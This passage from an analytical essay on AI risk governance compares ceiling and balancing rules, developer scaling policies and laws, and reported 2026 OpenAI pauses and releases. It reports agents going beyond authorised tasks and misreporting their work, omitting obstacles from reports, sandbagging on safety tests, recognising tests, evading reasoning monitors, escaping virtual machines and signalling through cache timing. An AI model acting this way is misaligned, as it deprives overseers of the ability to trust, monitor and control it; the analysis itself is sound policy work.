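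Rivals make slowing down difficult. According to the AI Futures Project, whose judgements Gan uses, the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The second of Amodei's extra years would therefore require the rival to slow down too, or to fall further behind. Amodei wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models. These would lengthen the lead, but they also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. President Trump also refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

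The marginal-risk argument applies to waiting too. If a rival really would cause the same harm anyway, waiting has no option value.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is likely to end badly but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. A slowdown could suit such a company because it might preserve its lead. This is a good argument for having somebody else set the pace, but it does not show that the present pace is right.

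In November, Amodei (2026) followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also objects to treating the risk as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability, since its size depends on how developers build and test their systems. Most of the models in this section support this view, because their results change far more with the productivity of safety research than with the date of deployment.

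### Slowing new models or withdrawing agents

Amodei's proposal would leave every existing agent in use. The holiday-home company could keep its coding agent and would only wait longer for a better one. The arguments for delay are weaker when applied to withdrawing existing agents.

In Gan's scenarios, danger builds up each month a model is in use, so advancing more slowly prolongs that danger. But it gives researchers more time before each advance, and meanwhile the existing agents continue to earn money, do useful work and reveal their faults. Withdrawing the agents ends the monthly danger from external use, but it also ends the income, the useful work and the discovery of faults.

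The two policies also compete for the same chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In the main scenario, where capability research uses half of the chips, customers lose less by giving up some of their own computing power if they can use the chips that become free when capability research ends. Otherwise they lose less if capability research is slowed. They also lose less that way whenever capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of the chips. By Gan's reading of its accounts, one leading developer is already above that level, so in its case Amodei is right to take computing power from capability research first.

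Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk suggested a third option. He thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Doing this for a few months would be worthwhile because it would protect outsiders from a new agent's mistakes while the developer tested it. As a lasting policy, it seems the worst of the three options. Customers would lose the benefits, developers would keep using their strongest models to build stronger ones, and outsiders would have fewer chances to see what those models do.

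The case for withdrawing an existing agent must therefore rest mainly on what that agent does. The bookkeeping company had good reason to withdraw its agent from irreversible tasks, where it cost more in expected losses and review than it saved. The company could do this in an afternoon, and return the tasks later if a better agent or backup made the savings exceed the costs.

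## The rules that developers and governments apply

The bookkeeping company can decide for itself which tasks to take away from its agent, but a developer that trains a new model decides for millions of users and for people who will never use it. Several developers have published rules on when they will hold a model back, and governments have started to require such rules. The rules take two forms, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

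### Ceilings and balances

A ceiling forbids any risk above a set level, however large the benefit. The Delaney Clause in American food law is a strict ceiling that bars additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed it in 1958 and extended it to colourings in 1960. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration applied it to a red dye that caused tumours in rats, although the agency saw no evidence of danger to people.

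A balancing rule allows a risk if the benefit justifies it. Drug approval works this way. Regulators accept a cancer drug that makes patients very ill if it is likely to prolong their lives, but they would reject a headache pill with the same side effects. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, yet in 1998 American regulators approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy.

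The next table shows the results of applying both rules to three invented AI models. The assumed loss from a catastrophe is 8,000 trillion dollars, as in the earlier break-even calculation, and the ceiling is an added risk of 1 in 500,000.

| Model | Yearly benefit | Added risk | Expected loss | Under the ceiling | Under the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | forbidden | allowed |
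| B | $2 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | $8 billion | allowed | forbidden |
| C | $50 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | forbidden | forbidden |

The balance gives the better answer each time if the figures are right, but the figures usually come from the developer. If the developer of model C claimed a benefit of 100 billion dollars instead of 50 billion, the model would pass the balance test but still fail the ceiling test. A ceiling therefore protects people against exaggerated benefits, but not against understated risks. Model C would pass both tests if its developer put the added risk at 1 in 1,000,000.

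Drug approval also has two safeguards that decisions about AI mostly lack. A patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, and can refuse it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hit people who gained nothing from AI. A regulator decides on a drug after seeing the trial evidence, while AI developers mostly decide about their own models.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, originally required specified safeguards once a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. The company promised not to train or release models without those safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

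The newer policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), mainly weighs benefits against risks. In the policy, which took effect on 8 July, the company says it aims to make sure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that estimates the danger left after its safeguards and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The policy does not specify how to measure the benefits, or how much benefit would justify a given risk.

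Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models may be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND has said that the highest level of security against model theft is not currently possible.

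The company could have kept its ceilings by defining the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

That last argument is a serious objection to a ceiling that binds only one company. But the difficulty with tests is also a problem for weighing risks against benefits. If Anthropic cannot tell whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, it cannot reliably compare that danger with the model's benefits. Under the old policy, it applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt, which weighing risks against benefits doesn't require.

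Anthropic still recommends limits on risk for the whole industry. For example, it thinks a developer whose AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets should make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. This applies however large the systems' benefits are. But Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't, and it has committed to delay in only two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, which could fully replace its researchers or have contributed to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

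| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |

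The table leaves out a close race against a careless rival, which is the case in the two-developer game where the temptation to rush does the most damage. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. The first commitment may also have little effect at present. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close.

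The policy has extra requirements for the marginal-risk argument. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to it, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what the world gains from its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. These requirements make the argument harder to use carelessly, but they don't limit the risk that the board and the trust may accept.

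### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rule is closer to a fixed limit on risk, because it makes no allowance for a model's benefits. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, and one at the Critical level could create new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

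OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient, though. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's framework also includes a limited form of the marginal-risk argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall risk does not rise.

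The framework also leaves out most of the misbehaviour that deployers encounter. OpenAI tracks only dangers that could be severe and either instant or impossible to remedy. It has thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In 2025 it listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as research areas, but did not attach comparable release requirements to them. An agent that erases one company's bookings is far below any of these thresholds.

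OpenAI has since added safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, which are research in isolated environments, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know whether the model behaves well. Once the model has wider access, safety depends more on the model's own behaviour. This staged approach suits agents better than a capability test alone, because the same model can be safe in a sealed environment and dangerous with a company's credentials.

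Google DeepMind adopted a similar framework in 2024. Its September 2025 version lists critical capability levels and requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that reaches one. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has also described stronger safeguards as a trade-off with innovation and access, so it weighs benefits earlier, when it chooses how strict the safeguards should be.

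### What the laws require

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A developer that signs must set criteria in advance for which risks it will accept, with a margin for error, and may go ahead only if the risk meets those criteria. This limits the risk a developer can take, but the developer proposes the limit and has to justify it to the EU's AI Office.

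The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the burden of avoiding it, so developers would probably have had to weigh the two, and a judge could have overruled them. The governor's amendments weakened the act and brought it close to California's law, which relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

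Anthropic describes the New York, California and EU rules together as requiring developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Such a law can hold a developer to its own framework, but it may give the state no grounds to stop a dangerous release that the framework permits. Any further state law, including Illinois's SB 315, should be judged by whether it lets the state refuse a release or only makes the developer explain one.

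Developers may also keep separate documents for the law and for their own decisions. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the European and Californian requirements. According to that document, the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic likewise uses a plain-language definition in its policy and addresses the legal definitions elsewhere. A regulator who checks only the legal document could therefore miss the reasoning behind a release.

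### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI had to apply its rules repeatedly between August and November 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some for GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller jobs under stricter rules. It delayed a large training run for a later version of Astra until 28 August.

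OpenAI's new controls required 20 per cent more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The article cites a spokesperson who said that OpenAI would not directly pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

They also failed to prevent the escape of 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI's pause and its cancellation of that model were separate decisions.

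On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

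Jain's explanation comes close to weighing the benefits of an agent against its misbehaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Jain as saying that a developer has to find the right line between a model that stays within its task and one that gives up lazily at an obstacle. For the bookkeeping company, a lazy agent leaves ledgers uncorrected, and an overeager one may change ledgers it had no permission to touch. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but OpenAI decided that the extra persistence was not worth the extra overreach. Jain gave no figure for either, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

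Jain also said that OpenAI tries to develop models safely inside the company but has an "extremely high bar" for those it releases. ITPro reported that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Because the worst incidents happened during training and tests, much of the danger remains even with a high bar for release.

Training restarted on 1 October, so the second pause lasted 11 days at most. This time OpenAI cut the models off from the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company built an offline copy of web material for agents to practise on, and that it considers live access unnecessary for training and most testing. If live access is indeed unnecessary, OpenAI could have avoided much of the danger earlier without making the models much worse. It plans to restore access when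 better safeguards "justify" it, but has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

Isolation also needs constant checking. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept a few connections for jobs such as logging and authentication. It later had its own agents attack these connections, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. According to Engadget, agents also escaped from the virtual machines that separated them from the underlying computers, and found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed the virtual machines' weaknesses and now monitors for attempts to collaborate.

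The pauses show that a developer will stop work after a serious failure. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay, because together they lasted less than a month, compared with a year in Gan's scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers who had expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October waited between about two and seven weeks longer for a better model. OpenAI has not yet faced a situation in which safety required it to give up a year's sales.

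### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, on the day it released the models. thezvi quotes the card's findings at length. The table gives the levels OpenAI assigned to each model.

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High | High |
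| AI self-improvement | High | below High |

None of these levels prevents a release, because OpenAI's ceiling applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. The company gave only a small group of separately approved users access to the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. It also expanded its monitoring for misbehaviour and isolated models more strictly during training and testing.

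On most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI found that both were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports and were easier to trick into answering forbidden requests. Because they were easier to trick, OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

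Similar test scores can hide worse behaviour if a model recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of ordinary tasks, recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then measure a rate of

*r* × (1 − *a*)

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is more aware of tests than the earlier model, which makes its unchanged alignment scores less reassuring. Suppose the old model recognised half of its tests, the new one recognises three quarters, and neither misbehaves in tests it recognises. Equal scores would then mean that the new model misbehaves twice as often in ordinary work. In practice, a model may still misbehave in a test it recognises.

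The obstacles missing from the model's report matter for the same reason. In its analysis of AI self-improvement, OpenAI lists several ways a model could corrupt research, including altering test results and giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. It notes that such contributions may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. A model that leaves a known problem out of its report may not be trying to corrupt research, but it still gives researchers a misleading account. OpenAI had also just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be much better in this respect than the cancelled model, but OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra.

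OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. It also reports a gain of 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work. OpenAI cut its standard prices by 20 per cent as well. Cheaper, better work of this kind would raise *G* for many deployers.

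OpenAI also puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5 per cent of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, and that the score gives partial credit. The comparison is therefore less exact than it looks, and a partly correct set of accounts may be worth very little to a client.

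OpenAI does not appear to have published any calculation that weighs these benefits against the risks. It advertised the gains in the launch announcement and described the dangers in the system card. It did acknowledge one trade-off on 18 November, when it said that its new requirements slow releases but give it more confidence in them. Its framework does not require such a calculation, because the only test is whether the safeguards are sufficient.

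Such a calculation could show that an upgrade benefits the bookkeeping company but harms society as a whole. Suppose a new model raises the gain per task from 12 to 13 dollars but leaves more problems out of its reports, so reviewers of irreversible tasks prevent 80 per cent of the losses instead of 90. The company gains 100,000 dollars a year from cheaper work and loses 54,000 from additional damage, so it should upgrade. But outsiders lose another 81,000 dollars, which makes society 35,000 dollars a year worse off. The launch announcement would have included the extra dollar per task, but neither it nor the system card would have included the loss to outsiders.

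Safeguards also have small drawbacks for users, which the comparison should include. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary chats, which OpenAI began offering to paying ChatGPT users in late November, refused legitimate requests slightly more often in difficult tests.

### The case against self-assessment

Critics' main objection to these frameworks is that the company that profits from a release also decides whether it is safe. OpenAI judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient, and Anthropic judges whether a release's benefits justify its risks. Both can rewrite their rules, as Anthropic did in February. Both also face commercial pressure, because a developer that cancels a release gives rivals time to win customers. In its launch announcement for GPT-6.2, OpenAI repeatedly compares the model's scores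 and costs with those of Anthropic's model.

Self-assessment would be a problem even for a developer that ignored its profits, because some of its evidence comes from the models it is judging. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if GPT-6 Astra secretly tried to do badly on a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was doing this on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI's later findings about Astra's safety research partly supported his concern. Staff complaints had alerted the company to the problem about two weeks before it released the model, but it did not publish the findings until November.

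Monitoring may be getting less reliable too. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors in some tests. thezvi accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the model's reasoning and its actions. But he expects monitoring the reasoning will soon be of little use where it matters most, and he sees no sign of a plan to fix this.

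OpenAI replies that it does not depend on any single safeguard. It sees the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal use with tools. It can also point out that it cancelled a finished model, paused training twice and published findings that made its own products look worse. Even thezvi credits the company for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement and for plainly reporting the weaker resistance to tricks.

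These replies show that OpenAI sometimes uses its discretion to be careful, but not what it would do under greater pressure. The company has said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he meant his comments about slowing down.

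Outside evaluators already check part of the companies' work, and they can find things that developers miss. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra was only slightly better at biology than GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside group, found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with new threats. On cybersecurity, AISI placed the model among the most capable, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

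Disagreements like these make it hard to know how close the model is to the Critical level for biology, for which OpenAI has begun to prepare. thezvi suspects that Astra noticed some of the tests and held back. If so, outsiders face the same difficulty as the company. But several independent tests at least show that there is uncertainty, whereas a reader who had only OpenAI's results would probably have concluded that little had changed.

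Anthropic's policy has the more detailed rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report and publish their criticism, including whether they think the redactions in the public version were reasonable. METR's criticism of the February report shows that outside reviewers can find important gaps.

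A report automatically requires outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, though probably not with its newest released model, so people could disagree about when the requirement starts to apply.

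Timing weakens the review further. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days, by which time the company may already have acted. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board considers the report. It also commissions a yearly third-party check of whether it followed its procedures, but it could follow them and still make a bad decision.

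Giving evaluators the power to block a release would bring the rules much closer to those for drugs. The evaluators could be slow, and they could hold back a useful agent or approve a dangerous one. They would also need better tests than anyone has now. But they would not earn money from a release, and they could apply the same standard to every developer, so no developer could use the excuse that a careless rival will go ahead anyway. Anthropic itself recommends something similar in its policy, which says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether those arguments are good enough.
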